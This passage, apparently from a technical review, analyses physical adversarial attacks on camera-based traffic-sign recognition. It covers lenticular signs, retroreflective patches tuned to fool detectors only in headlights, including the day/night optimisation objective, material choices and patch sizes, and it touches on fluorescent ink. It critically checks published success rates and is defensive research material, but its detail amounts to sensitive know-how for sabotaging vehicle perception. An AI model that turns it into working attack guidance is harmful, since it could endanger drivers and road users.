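The viewing angle also stays at zero only for the centre of the sign. The driver sees the top and bottom edges at 0.9 degrees either side of zero from 25 metres away, and at 4.4 degrees from 5 metres. If the angle at which the picture changes were close enough to zero to fall between the driver and the camera, both would see part of one picture and part of the other.

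Drivers' eye heights also vary. The angle at which the picture changes is so close to the driver's line of sight that a taller driver, or one in a different model of car, could easily see the picture meant for the camera.

A sign at eye height would also be lower than the rules allow. A 76 cm sign centred 1.2 metres above the road would have its bottom edge at 0.8 metres, about half the minimum height in rural areas and well under half the minimum in built-up ones. An attacker can ignore the rules, but a sign this low is more noticeable, and parked cars could easily hide it.

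### No road test since 2018

No later team appears to have tested a lenticular traffic sign from a moving car. Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 survey of attacks on sign recognition relied entirely on the 2018 paper for its account of lenticular printing. The evidence is still nine classifications of three prints, all from 1.9 metres away.

*Constructing Printable Surfaces with View-Dependent Appearance* (2023) replaces the lenses of a lenticular print with tiny coloured bars of different heights, which hide and reveal one another as the viewer moves. A computer optimises the heights and colours, for up to five views in the published examples. These newer surfaces reproduced sharp lines and fine detail better than a lenticular design, but colours from one view leaked slightly more into the others. The sharper picture would be of little use on a road, because the driver and the camera look from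 almost the same direction.

A more promising approach for an attacker is to exploit how one camera's viewing angle changes over time, which does not require the driver and the camera to see different things. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed camouflage pattern for the side of a vehicle. As another car passes, its camera sees the pattern from a changing angle, and its software misplaces the vehicle a little more in each frame. The tracking software then infers that the vehicle is cutting in.

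In the best result, 87.5% of attacks made the simulated planning software brake hard. The team added the camouflage digitally to recorded driving scenes, and optimised it using either the attacked model or a substitute. The pattern contains no lenses and the attack does not involve traffic signs. Unlike with a lenticular sign, everyone can see the pattern, and only its effect on the software is hidden.

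## Retroreflective patches: how a patch that matches the sign by day changes it in headlights

Lenticular prints fail on the road because the driver and the camera are in almost the same direction from the sign. Retroreflective patches avoid this problem because they rely on the difference between daylight and headlights. Ordinary traffic signs are also retroreflective, so a patch changes the camera image only if it returns light differently from the sign around it.

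### How glass beads and microprisms send light back

A matt surface scatters light from headlamps in every direction, so very little of it returns to the car. A retroreflective surface sends much of the light back in a narrow beam centred on the direction it came from. The beam typically extends 2 to 3 degrees on either side of its centre (Sørensen, 2012, *Performance of retroreflective road equipment*). Concentrating the light in this way usually makes an object 10 to 1,000 times brighter in headlights than ordinary reflection would.

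Signs have this property because a thin retroreflective sheeting covers their faces. One kind of sheeting contains tiny glass beads with a metal layer behind them. Each bead focuses incoming light on a small spot of the metal, which reflects it back through the bead. Glass beads are poor lenses, so the returned beam is fairly wide, and some light spreads into a faint halo that extends 20 degrees or more from the centre.

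The other kind contains microprisms, each with three faces that meet at right angles like the inside corner of a box. Each face reverses one component of a ray's direction, so a ray travelling in direction (x, y, z) leaves the first face as (x, y, −z), the second as (−x, y, −z) and the third as (−x, −y, −z), opposite to its original direction. Microprisms lose less light than beads and can produce a narrower beam, so they look brighter to a viewer close to the headlamp.

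Microprisms work less well with light from the side. Most have no metal coating and rely on total internal reflection, in which light inside the plastic bounces off the boundary with the air. This works only if the ray strikes the boundary at more than about 40 degrees from the perpendicular. When light arrives about 22 degrees from straight ahead, half of the prisms in the classic layout can stop returning it.

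The sheeting gets its colour from pigments or from a translucent film on top, according to the Manual of Traffic Signs. The beads or prisms underneath largely determine how much light it returns. A red patch can therefore match a red sign in daylight but return far more light than the sign at night.

### How engineers measure and grade the sheeting

The coefficient of retroreflection is the standard measure of how much light a material returns:

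$$R_A = \frac{I}{E \cdot A}$$

E is the illuminance at the surface in lux, A is the area of the material in square metres, and I is the luminous intensity, in candelas, of the light returned in one chosen direction. The unit is candelas per lux per square metre.

A perfect white matt surface, lit and viewed from straight ahead, has a coefficient of retroreflection of 1/π, or about 0.32. Sørensen gives about 75 for the oldest common type of white bead sheeting and more than 200 for a later type, both at the centre of the beam. White microprism sheeting can reach several hundred. Coloured sheeting returns less because the colour absorbs part of the light.

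Each value of the coefficient applies only at a stated entrance angle and observation angle. The entrance angle is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the sign's face, so it grows when a car lights the sign from one side. The observation angle is the angle at the sign between the headlamp and the viewer or camera. Because the returned beam is narrow, changing the observation angle by one degree can affect the coefficient more than changing the entrance angle by ten degrees.

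American specifications divide sheeting into numbered types. In the classification that Tsuruoka and colleagues use, Types I to III contain glass beads, while Types IV, VIII, IX and XI contain microprisms. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Retroreflective Sheeting for Traffic Control* (2019) gives optical requirements for sheeting under evaluation, but not for signs already on the road.

### What road rules require of an ordinary sign

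FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) requires most signs to be retroreflective or illuminated. It also requires road agencies to have a method for keeping their signs' retroreflection above minimum levels, which apply at an observation angle of 0.2 degrees and an entrance angle of 4 degrees.

For white lettering on red, as on a stop sign, the minimum coefficient is 35 for the white and 7 for the red. The white must also return at least three times as much light as the red. For black lettering on white, as on an American speed limit sign, the white must reach 50, and the black must be opaque and not retroreflective.

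On a stop sign that only just meets these minimums, the letters return five times as much light as the red background. A red patch with a coefficient of 7 would blend into the background both by day and at night. A red patch with a coefficient of 35 would return as much light as the letters, so the camera would record a bright shape that is not part of the sign. On a speed limit sign, a black retroreflective patch would appear bright in headlights where a genuine sign stays dark.

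The contrast therefore depends on the sign as well as the patch. A patch can stand out more on an old sign close to the minimum than on a new one covered in bright microprism sheeting. Tsuruoka's team specifies the patch materials carefully but gives no coefficient for the test signs, so it is hard to tell how typical the contrast in its experiments was.

### How much light reaches the camera as the car approaches

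The camera sits well above the headlamps, so the observation angle grows as the car gets closer. The angle is about tan⁻¹(g/x), the formula already used for lenticular prints, except that g is now the height of the camera above the headlamps. If g is 0.6 metres, the angle is 0.7 degrees at 50 metres and 2.3 degrees at 15 metres, so the camera moves from well inside the returned beam to its edge.

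CEN's *Fixed vertical road traffic signs* (2008), a draft from the European standards body, includes a worked example with coefficients for a white sheeting at several observation angles. The next table matches them to distances for the 0.6-metre gap, at an entrance angle of 5 degrees.

| Distance to the sign | Observation angle | Coefficient of retroreflection | Brightness compared with 49 m |
|---|---|---|---|
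| 104 m | 0.33° | 432 | 66% |
| 69 m | 0.5° | 340 | 92% |
| 49 m | 0.7° | 230 | 100% |
| 34 m | 1.0° | 103 | 74% |
| 23 m | 1.5° | 28.2 | 36% |
| 15 m | 2.3° | No value | No value |

The coefficient falls by 88% between 49 and 23 metres, but the sheeting's brightness falls less because more light reaches the sign as the car approaches. Sørensen estimates that the illuminance is roughly proportional to the distance to the power of −1.4, so halving the distance multiplies it by about 2.6. The last column combines the two effects. The sheeting is brightest at about 50 metres and has lost almost two-thirds of that brightness by 23 metres.

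The draft has no value for this sheeting beyond 1.5 degrees. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Coefficient of Retroreflection of Retroreflective Sheeting* says its method is useful for observation angles between 0.1 and 2.0 degrees, and the view from 15 metres is outside that range too. The trend suggests a coefficient well below 28.

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any of the patches in the experiments. Sheeting that reflects a wider beam would fade less. The calculation ignores the sideways distance between the camera and the headlamps. If each headlamp is 0.6 metres to one side of the camera, the observation angle rises to 1.0 degree at 50 metres and 3.2 degrees at 15 metres.

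The entrance angle has a smaller effect on most approaches. At an observation angle of 0.7 degrees, the example sheeting's coefficient falls from 230 at an entrance angle of 5 degrees to 198 at 15 degrees and 97 at 30 degrees. A rural sign 5.8 metres to the side of the camera, the distance used in the previous section, has an entrance angle of about 7 degrees at 50 metres and 21 degrees at 15 metres.

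The sign fades along with the patch, so the patch's effect on the model depends on the ratio of their brightness. If both materials have beams of the same shape, this ratio stays the same throughout the approach. A microprism patch on a bead sign would tend to stand out most from far away and lose its extra brightness close up, because its beam is narrower.

The driver's eyes are usually lower than the camera and closer in height to the headlamps, so the driver is likely to see the patch at least as brightly as the camera does. Someone standing 1.5 metres to the side of a headlamp 15 metres from the sign has an observation angle of 5.7 degrees, which is outside the main reflected beam.

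### From a white rectangle to a physical model

Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues tested a simple form of the idea in *WIP*, a workshop paper from February 2024. They photographed a stop sign at night, lit by a headlamp, then used a detector to find the sign in the picture and divided the sign into a grid of 50 cells. Their software painted cells white to imitate patches and searched for the arrangement that most reduced the detector's confidence in the stop sign. It used a beam search, which keeps only the few best arrangements at each step (here, three) and tries to extend them.

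This model of the patch left out most of the physics. It treated every patch as pure white, whatever its material, and assumed that the headlamp was level with the centre of the sign and pointed straight at it. Success rates in the simulation differed considerably from those with real patches, and the team listed realistic reflection and differences in height between headlamp and sign as future work.

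The full paper, from November 2025, replaces the white rectangle with a model based on measurements. The team chose one glass-bead and three microprism materials, which cover a wide range of grades. They attached each material to a sign, lit the sign with a headlamp from 15 metres away and photographed it with a type of camera used in automated driving.

The team then reproduced these photographs in Blender, a 3D rendering program. Blender can simulate mirrors and matt surfaces but has no setting for retroreflection, so the team treated each patch as a mirror that always faces the incoming light. Such a mirror reflects light straight back to its source, as a retroreflective surface would.

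Three settings make this mirror behave like a particular material. The first is the strength of the reflection, which the team calculated from the coefficient on the manufacturer's data sheet:

$$r = \frac{\pi R'}{\cos\beta \, \cos\nu}$$

R′ is the coefficient of retroreflection, β is the entrance angle, and ν is the angle between the line to the camera and the perpendicular to the sign. The result is the material's brightness relative to a perfect white matt surface. Even at the minimum coefficient for a red background, 7, the red of a stop sign is about 22 times as bright as that surface in the direction of the headlamp.

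The second setting is the colour of the reflection, which depends on the headlamp's spectrum and on how much of each wavelength the surface reflects. The third is roughness, which controls how widely the light spreads. Roughness is hard to measure directly, so the team adjusted it until the simulated colour was as close as possible to the photographed one.

The simulated headlamp produces 3,400 lumens, the same as the high-beam setting of the lamp in the 2024 experiment, and spreads this light evenly over a circle. The paper gives the spread angle as 5 radians, which is impossible for such a beam. If the team meant 5 degrees, the paper's formula gives about 630 lux at a sign 15 metres away.

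Dipped headlamps send far less light towards signs because they must avoid dazzling other drivers. Sørensen gives an average of about 75 candelas above the main beam for a clean headlamp and 150 for one with a normal film of dirt. Two such headlamps would put about 1 lux on a sign at 15 metres. The sign and the patch receive the same light, so the ratio of their brightness would not change. However, the patch would be less likely to overexpose the camera, and daylight or street lighting would mask it more easily.

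### One goal for the day and another for the night

With the simulated material in place, a search chooses the position and size of the patch. Tsuruoka and colleagues wanted the model to read the sign normally by day and fail at night. Their objective is equivalent to

$$\min_{x,\,y,\,W,\,H} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\, L(X_{\text{night}}) - \lambda\, L(X_{\text{day}}) \Big]$$

Here x and y are the patch's position, and W and H are its width and height. X_night and X_day are simulated pictures of the same sign in headlights and in daylight. L is the model's confidence in the true sign, so the score is lowest when this confidence is low at night and high by day. λ sets the balance between the two goals, and the team found that a value of 1 worked best.

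The table shows how the objective ranks three candidate patches with λ = 1. The confidences are invented.

| Candidate | Confidence at night | Confidence by day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at night, harmless by day | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.75 |
| Works at night, also disrupts by day | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Hardly any effect | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The search ranks the first candidate higher even though the second is slightly more effective at night. As in the attacks on logos, the search averages each score over random changes, here to the lighting and camera angle.

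The paper calls the daytime half of the objective a stealth loss, but it measures only whether a model still recognises the sign. It contains nothing about whether a person would notice the patch. Two other rules are meant to take care of that. The renderer always gives the patch the colour of the part of the sign beneath it, and the patch must obey an area limit:

$$W \times H \;\le\; \text{MPR} \times W_{\text{box}} \times H_{\text{box}}$$

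W_box and H_box are the width and height of the smallest upright rectangle that contains the sign, and MPR is the largest share of this rectangle that the patch may cover. The team tested limits between 0.0625 and 0.25. On a speed limit sign of 24 by 30 inches, the smallest limit allows a patch of 45 square inches, or a square about 17 cm across, and the largest allows four times that area. A stop sign's face fills 83% of its rectangle, so a patch at the largest limit would cover 30% of the face, and hiding it would depend mainly on the colour match.

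The optimisers for logos used gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the model's output. The team's Blender simulation does not supply gradients, so the team used a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which tries a set of candidates, compares the best with the rest and proposes new ones that resemble the best. This makes the attack black-box, but it needs the model's confidence score. A production car normally shows the driver a sign without that score, so an attacker would probably have to optimise the patch on another model and rely on the attack transferring to the car's.

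### What the camera recorded by day and by night

The team published the colours that the camera recorded for red samples of the four materials, in daylight of 600 lux and at night in the headlamp's beam. Each colour has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255.

| Material | By day | In headlights | Distance from pure white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass beads, Type I | 110, 47, 25 | 255, 246, 80 | 175 |
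| Microprisms, Types III and IV | 86, 33, 17 | 252, 244, 156 | 100 |
| Microprisms, Type VIII | 93, 39, 24 | 255, 255, 189 | 66 |
| Microprisms, Type XI | 94, 36, 18 | 255, 255, 254 | 0.6 |

By day, all four materials are dark red and close to the red of the stop sign. They differ from it by 12 to 38, measured as the straight-line distance between RGB values, where black and white are 442 apart. In headlights, the bead material appears yellow in the camera image and the brightest microprism material appears white.

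A red film does not normally return white light, so overexposure probably explains much of this change. Once the red value reaches 255 it cannot rise, while the green and blue values can keep rising towards it. Five of the twelve night values are at this limit and several others are close to it. The measurements therefore understate how much brighter the materials became, and they would change with a different exposure or headlamp. A driver may see a bright red patch where the camera records a yellow or white one.

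The distance between a material's day and night colours ranges from 252 to 360, which is large, but it doesn't show how strongly the patch stands out from the rest of the sign at night. The sign also brightens in headlights, and the published table doesn't give its night colour.

### Why assuming a white reflection misleads

The team repeated the search assuming that every patch reflects pure white, to find out whether the detailed model was worth the effort. The table compares attack success rates in simulation, defined as the share of attempts in which the recognition model failed to detect the sign or misclassified it.

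| Material | Area limit | Search assuming white | Search using the measured material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass beads, Type I | 0.1875 | 25% | 70% |
| | 0.25 | 40% | 90% |
| Microprisms, Types III and IV | 0.1875 | 40% | 60% |
| | 0.25 | 80% | 90% |
| Microprisms, Type VIII | 0.1875 | 35% | 50% |
| | 0.25 | 65% | 90% |
| Microprisms, Type XI | 0.1875 | 75% | 90% |
| | 0.25 | 100% | 95% |

Assuming that the patch reflects white does the most harm with the glass-bead material, whose reflection is furthest from white. The search chooses a position and size that would work for a white patch, but the real patch looks yellow. Researchers who relied on this assumption would conclude that glass-bead material, the cheapest option, is a weak threat, even though a better search more than doubles its success rate.

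With the Type XI material, the white assumption did better in one case, by 100% to 95%. This is unsurprising because the material looks white to the camera. The 15-point gain at the smaller area limit is harder to explain by colour, and may come from the more realistic strength and spread of the reflection, or from chance. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each may be based on as few as 20 attempts.

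### Does the reflection stay constant as the car approaches?

Tsuruoka and colleagues say that the strength of the reflection, r in the formula above, varies by less than 2% between 15 and 50 metres, and they treat it as constant while the car moves. Their calculation is correct for the effect of the two cosines. For a sign 1.85 metres to the side and 0.75 metres above the headlamp, the cosines raise r by 1.8% at 15 metres and 0.2% at 50 metres, compared with a very distant view.

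But the calculation changes only the cosines and keeps the coefficient R′ fixed. R′ depends on the observation angle, and in the example sheeting it falls by 88% between 49 and 23 metres. The observation angle changes even in the team's own proof, which includes a sideways gap of half the car's width, 0.9 metres. That gap makes the angle 1.0 degree at 50 metres and 3.4 degrees at 15 metres.

The coefficient on a data sheet also applies to a much more distant view. With a gap of 0.6 metres between headlamp and camera, the standard observation angle of 0.2 degrees corresponds to a sign 172 metres away. FHWA says that standard combinations of test angles are not meant to represent a vehicle lighting a roadside sign on a typical road.

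The fitted roughness may correct part of this error. It spreads the simulated reflection around its central direction, so a camera further from the headlamp should receive less light. However, the team fitted it only to photographs taken at 15 metres, so the simulated patch may not fade correctly at other distances.

The team's own experiments provide some evidence that the patch's reflection is not constant. With the sign 15 metres away, raising the camera above the headlamp gives an observation angle of about 1 degree at 25 cm and 1.9 degrees at 50 cm. Against a classifier, the attack's success rate on a stop sign fell to 45% at 25 cm and to zero at 50 cm. Against a single-stage detector, and with speed limit signs, it stayed at 100%, so a dimmer patch can still be bright enough for some combinations of sign and model.

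Mounting the camera on the roof therefore weakens this attack, because the camera is then far from the headlamps. The same position gives a lenticular attack its best chance, because it is far from the driver's eyes. A roof camera 1.45 metres above the headlamps reaches an observation angle of 1.5 degrees when the sign is still 55 metres away, while a windscreen camera 0.6 metres above them does not reach that angle until 23 metres.

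## What retroreflective patches achieved in tests on research models

In simulation, an optimised patch disrupted some models every time and others almost never. Tsuruoka and colleagues tested patches on two American signs, a stop sign and a 65 mph speed limit sign, rendered as a camera would record them from 15 metres straight ahead. The single-stage systems were versions of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. For the two-stage system, they cropped each sign by hand and gave the crop to a classifier, so those results don't test the detector that would normally find the sign.

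### Optimised patches compared with random ones

As a baseline, the team generated 100 patches of random size and position under each of two area limits, 18.75% and 25% of the rectangle around the sign. All the patches imitated the brightest microprism material. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model missed or mislabelled the sign, with the result for the smaller limit first.

| Sign | Model and training data | Random patches | Optimised patches |
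|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Faster R-CNN, ARTS | 1%, 3% | 100%, 90% |
| Stop | Faster R-CNN, Mapillary | 1%, 0% | 5%, 0% |
| Stop | YOLOv5, ARTS | 13%, 8% | 100%, 90% |
| Stop | YOLOv5, COCO | 0%, 0% | 0%, 68% |
| Stop | Classifier, ARTS | 8%, 5% | 100%, 99% |
| Stop | Classifier, German signs | 24%, 19% | 100%, 100% |
| 65 mph | Faster R-CNN, ARTS | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| 65 mph | Faster R-CNN, Mapillary | 5%, 2% | 85%, 80% |
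| 65 mph | Classifier, ARTS | 6%, 2% | 100%, 100% |
| 65 mph | Classifier, LISA | 15%, 23% | 100%, 100% |

ARTS and LISA are collections of American road images. Mapillary covers many countries, but the team kept only its American-style stop and speed limit signs.

Random patches never exceeded 24%, so a bright shape somewhere on the sign is usually not enough. But the comparison somewhat overstates the value of a well-chosen position, because the random patches also varied in size and some were presumably well below the limit.

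Several success rates for optimised patches fall when the limit on patch size rises. A larger limit still allows every smaller patch, so the best available patch cannot get worse, and the search must sometimes have failed to find it.

The clearest exception to the high success rates is the Mapillary detector's performance on stop signs. This detector had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images in the study, so low accuracy does not always make a model easy to attack. The team suggests that training on only two kinds of sign gave it more robust features for stop signs. A simpler explanation may be that it had almost no wrong labels available. A disturbed stop sign looks nothing like a 65 mph sign, so the patch had to make the detector miss the sign entirely. The COCO detector, whose only road sign label is "stop sign", also withstood the smaller patches.

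### Why a speed limit sign needs a smaller patch

To separate the effects of size and material, the team generated 100 patches for each combination of four area limits and four materials, and tested them on YOLOv5 and the classifier, both trained on ARTS. Attacks on speed limit signs succeeded in every attempt, even at the smallest limit, 6.25% of the rectangle. Attacks on stop signs needed the brightest material and more area, and reached 100% success at a limit of 12.5% for the classifier and 18.75% for YOLOv5.

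Tsuruoka's team gives two reasons. First, speed limit signs share a shape and differ only in their numbers, so they are easy to confuse, whereas a stop sign has a distinctive octagonal shape and lettering. Second, even a small reflection stands out against a white background. This reason is less convincing, because the white of a regulation sign is also bright in headlights. Elsewhere the paper describes the speed limit patches as black, and a black patch that lights up would change the apparent shape of the print.

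Dividing the same total area among several patches made the attack less effective when that area was small. At the smallest area limit, a single patch disrupted the classifier in 70% of attempts, and two half-sized patches did so in 5%. At the largest limit, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts with up to five patches.

### Transfer between models

The team tested transfer only in simulation.

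| Built on → tested on | Stop sign | 65 mph sign |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN → YOLOv5, both trained on ARTS | 55% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 → Faster R-CNN, both trained on ARTS | 55% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, ARTS → Mapillary | 0% | 55% |
| Faster R-CNN, Mapillary → ARTS | 65% | 100% |
| Classifier, ARTS → German signs or LISA | 94% | 99% |
| Classifier, German signs or LISA → ARTS | 0% | 65% |
| Between four classifier designs (12 pairs) | 25% to 100% | 40% to 95% |

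Patches for speed limit signs transferred better between classifier designs on the whole. The paper describes their success rate as consistently above 90%, but its results reach 90% in only six of the twelve pairs.

Stop sign patches built on the small classifier disrupted three larger designs in 83% to 100% of attempts, but patches built on the larger designs disrupted the small one in only 25% to 55%. An attacker who knows nothing about a car's software could not tell in advance which case applied.

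Some of the variation may come from the search or the settings. In the comparison with random patches, speed limit patches built on the Mapillary detector disrupted that detector in 80% to 85% of attempts. In this test, the rate was 40%, and patches built on the ARTS detector did better, disrupting the Mapillary detector in 55% of attempts.

### Real patches seen from a fixed position

The 2024 pilot is useful because Tsuruoka and colleagues also photographed the stop sign without a patch. They used YOLOv3-tiny, a small, fast detector, and took about 20 photographs at each distance.

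| Distance | Missed without a patch | Missed with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0% | 50% |
| 5 m | 15% | 90% |
| 7 m | 45% | 50% |

At 5 metres, the patch added 75 percentage points to the miss rate. At 7 metres it added only 5, so nearly all of the 50% success rate came from misses that would have happened without the patch. At 5 metres, the attack worked in 65% of photographs taken from 30 degrees to one side and 35% of those taken from the same angle on the other side.

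The 2025 study used longer distances and more images, with 100 for each condition. The team mounted a headlamp and a camera on a trolley and tested YOLOv5 and the small classifier, both trained on ARTS. From 15 metres, the models recognised both signs in every image without a patch and in no image with a patch. This is the study's strongest evidence that the patches cause the errors, although the team had optimised the patches for that exact position.

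Raising the signs from 1.5 metres to 1.75 and then 2 metres made no difference to YOLOv5, which failed every time. Against the classifier, the attack's success rate on stop signs fell to 76% at 1.75 metres and was 78% at 2 metres. On speed limit signs, it was 100% at 1.75 metres and 78% at 2 metres. If these heights were measured to the centre of the sign, 2 metres is close to the American minimum for rural roads but about half a metre below the minimum for built-up areas.

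The team also placed a second car, with its headlights on, 7 metres behind the target vehicle or 2 metres to one side. The patch still worked in every image. Most of the second car's light would return to that car, so it would add little to what the target's camera records.

### How dark it has to be

Tsuruoka's team measured how much daylight weakens the attack on YOLOv5 by taking images every five minutes on clear evenings. Against the stop sign, the attack's success rate was 41.5% at 1,170 lux, 85.9% at 900 lux and 100% at 530 lux. The light fell to 900 lux about 20 minutes before sunset. Against the speed limit sign, the patch worked in more than 90% of images in light of up to 4,000 lux.

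The speed limit patch had a wider range even though its glass-bead material returns less light than the microprisms on the stop sign, so the speed limit sign must be easier to disrupt.

Both thresholds matter only if the headlights are on. UN Regulation No 48, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), requires automatic dipped headlights to switch on within two seconds when the light is below 1,000 lux and to switch off above 7,000 lux. The manufacturer decides how they behave between those levels. In a car that follows this rule, the headlights will be on in almost all conditions where the stop sign attack works. For the speed limit attack, whether they are on between 1,000 and 4,000 lux depends on the car and the driver. Matha, who writes about vehicle lighting, quotes a newer version of the regulation that also allows the headlights to respond to rain, fog or the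 time of day at 1,000 lux or more.

Light levels at dusk and in tunnels are well within the range of both attacks. In good weather, ground illumination drops from roughly 330 lux to 3.2 lux in the half hour after sunset, according to Green's *Illuminance as a Visibility Criterion*. The team estimates tunnel lighting at about 54 lux.

The case for these attacks is weaker in rain and cloud. The team puts overcast or rainy weather at about 100 lux, but the Advanced Buildings lighting guide *LUX* gives 1,000 to 30,000 lux for overcast days in North America. By the guide's figures, the stop sign attack would fail on most grey days, and the speed limit attack would work only on the darker ones. The team did not test either patch in rain.

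The thresholds also depend on the headlamp. The outdoor tests used a lamp with the same high-beam output as the simulated one. Daylight determines the sign's ordinary brightness and the headlamp determines how much the patch adds, so the threshold should change roughly in proportion to the headlamp light reaching the sign. If a dipped beam delivered a tenth as much light, the stop sign attack would start to work at about 90 lux of ambient light, some minutes after sunset.

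### Driving towards the sign

For the driving tests, the team put its camera in the middle of a Toyota Yaris's dashboard and drove towards each sign from 50 metres away at a constant 5, 15 or 25 km/h. It made five drives and calculated the share of frames with an error in each 5-metre stretch, down to 15 metres from the sign.

Both models failed to recognize speed limit signs correctly in at least 96% of frames, at every distance and speed tested. The results for the stop sign varied much more.

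| Model | Speed | 45–50 m | 40–45 m | 35–40 m | 30–35 m | 25–30 m | 20–25 m | 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 5 km/h | 100% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 61.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 15 km/h | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.4% | 73.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 km/h | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 44.5% |
| Classifier | 5 km/h | 94.9% | 98.6% | 93.4% | 67.1% | 70.1% | 60.9% | 55.6% |
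| Classifier | 15 km/h | 94.7% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 100% | 98.3% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Classifier | 25 km/h | 89.0% | 87.2% | 93.6% | 90.2% | 95.6% | 60.8% | 28.0% |

The paper reports a headline success rate of at least 93.4% beyond 35 metres. The attack reached that rate at 5 and 15 km/h, but its success rates against the classifier at 25 km/h included 87.2% and 89.0%.

Speed had no consistent effect. The fastest drives gave the lowest rates between 15 and 20 metres but some of the highest between 25 and 30 metres. A car at 25 km/h crosses a 5-metre stretch in 0.7 seconds, so each figure in those rows comes from a few brief passes, and differences of 20 or 30 percentage points may mean little.

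The team stresses the results beyond 35 metres because that is a typical braking distance at urban speeds. At the speeds it tested, however, a car that detected the sign late could still stop in time. A car travelling at 25 km/h that first recognised the stop sign from 20 metres away could stop by braking gently, at 1.2 m/s². At 50 km/h it would have to brake hard, at 4.8 m/s². The danger therefore depends on whether the patch works as well at 50 km/h as at 25 km/h, which no test covers.

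The high rates at long range also lack a baseline, because the team reports no drives past unpatched signs. With the simulation's camera settings, a 30-inch stop sign is about 120 pixels across at 15 metres but only about 37 at 50 metres. A model may miss some signs of that size even without a patch, as YOLOv3-tiny did at 7 metres. The missing baseline matters less for the speed limit sign, because recognition failed almost as often at 15 to 20 metres, where the static test had shown that both models could read it.

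In an earlier Japanese conference paper, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) reported a maximum attack success rate of 82% for stop signs in driving tests. The 2025 results reach 100% in several stretches of the approach to the sign. The increase is hard to interpret because the two papers may have used different patches or divided the approach differently.

### Whether the observation angle explains the failures

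The stop sign attack weakened as the car got closer, as it would if the reflected beam were narrow. The static test described earlier also fits this explanation. Raising the camera by 25 cm cut the classifier's stop sign errors to 45%, and raising it by 50 cm cut them to zero. Moving it 25 cm sideways also cut them to zero, but YOLOv5 still failed in 96% of images from that position, and the speed limit attack still worked every time.

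The observation angle alone cannot explain the results, even in the static test. Moving the camera 25 cm up or 25 cm sideways gives the same angle, 1.0 degree, but the attack succeeded 45% of the time after one move and never after the other. Sørensen (2004) notes in *Test methods for the coefficient of retroreflection of microprismatic sheeting materials* that a full description of retroreflection needs four angles, although standard tests usually vary only the observation and entrance angles. Microprism sheeting can therefore return different amounts of light above the lamp and beside it, which may explain the difference. Alternatively, the classifier may have been close to switching labels. The 100 images of a motionless scene are nearly identical, so a 45% success rate suggests a borderline case in which a slight change in brightness could change the label.

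The observation angle explains the driving results even less well. The classifier failed in 93% to 98% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, and in 28% to 78% between 15 and 20. If the dashboard camera was 0.3 metres above the headlamps and 0.6 metres to the side of each, the observation angle was 1.0 degree at 40 metres and 1.9 degrees at 20 metres, the same angles as in the static test. If the angle alone decided the outcome, the errors would have dropped to 45% or less at about 40 metres and disappeared by 20.

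The decline probably comes partly from the shrinking reflection and partly from the sign growing larger in the picture, which makes any sign easier to read. The headlamps' beam pattern may also matter, since a dipped beam puts less light on a sign as the car approaches and the sign rises above the beam. Comparing drives past patched and unpatched signs, and measuring the patch's brightness in each frame, would separate these causes.

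The tests also do not show why speed limit signs were unaffected. One possible reason is that their glass-bead patches reflect light in a wider beam, which would fade less close up. Another is that speed limit signs are easier to disrupt, as they were in simulation. The team did not drive past a stop sign with a glass-bead patch, which could have helped separate the two explanations.

### How typical the models and signs were

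All of these results come from one research group, which tested outdoors in clear weather and drove no faster than 25 km/h. The group had more accurate models than the ones it tested outdoors. The classifier it used outdoors labelled 81% of ordinary test images correctly, while versions trained on other data reached 98% and 99%. YOLOv5 had a mean average precision of 57.0%, on a measure that counts fairly loose boxes around signs as correct.

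Commercial systems can do much better. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qualcomm system that combines a camera with lidar. On the same measure, its detector scored 83% with the camera alone and 86% with both sensors, though on a different and much larger set of images. The complete system missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night. Lazar's team attributes the lower night rate partly to retroreflective signs standing out against a dark background, but warns that the true rate may be higher because human checkers also miss distant signs in the dark. Nobody has reported testing a patch on this system.

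The test signs may have been unusual. The pilot describes its stop sign only as a standard American design made of "reflective aluminum". The 2025 paper does not specify the sheeting. Its section on defences assumes that a normal sign scatters light diffusely, as matt paint does, but a sign that meets the FHWA minimums does not.

In headlights, regulation red sheeting is at least 22 times as bright as a matt surface. If the test signs were matt, the same patch would stand out that much less on a legal stop sign. If the test signs had regulation sheeting, the published rates already include this effect.

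## Other ways to show the camera what the driver does not see: fluorescent ink, infrared light and brief flashes

Retroreflective patches affect every car that approaches with its headlights on, so an attacker cannot choose the victim. Researchers have also tested effects that an attacker can switch on for one car or one moment. These use fluorescent ink, infrared light, or road signs that appear briefly in electronic adverts.

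### Fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp

A fluorescent molecule absorbs light of one wavelength and, a few nanoseconds later, emits light of a longer one. The energy of a photon (a single packet of light) is

$$E = \frac{hc}{\lambda}$$

where h is Planck's constant, c is the speed of light and λ is the wavelength. The molecule loses some of the absorbed energy to its surroundings, so the photon it emits has less energy and a longer wavelength. If it absorbs ultraviolet light at 350 nanometres and emits orange light at 600, the emitted photon carries 350/600, or 58%, of the original energy.

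Fluorescent ink hides the attack only until the ultraviolet lamp comes on. People cannot see the lamp's light, but it makes the ink glow orange, which both the driver and the camera can see. In this respect the ink is like a retroreflective patch.

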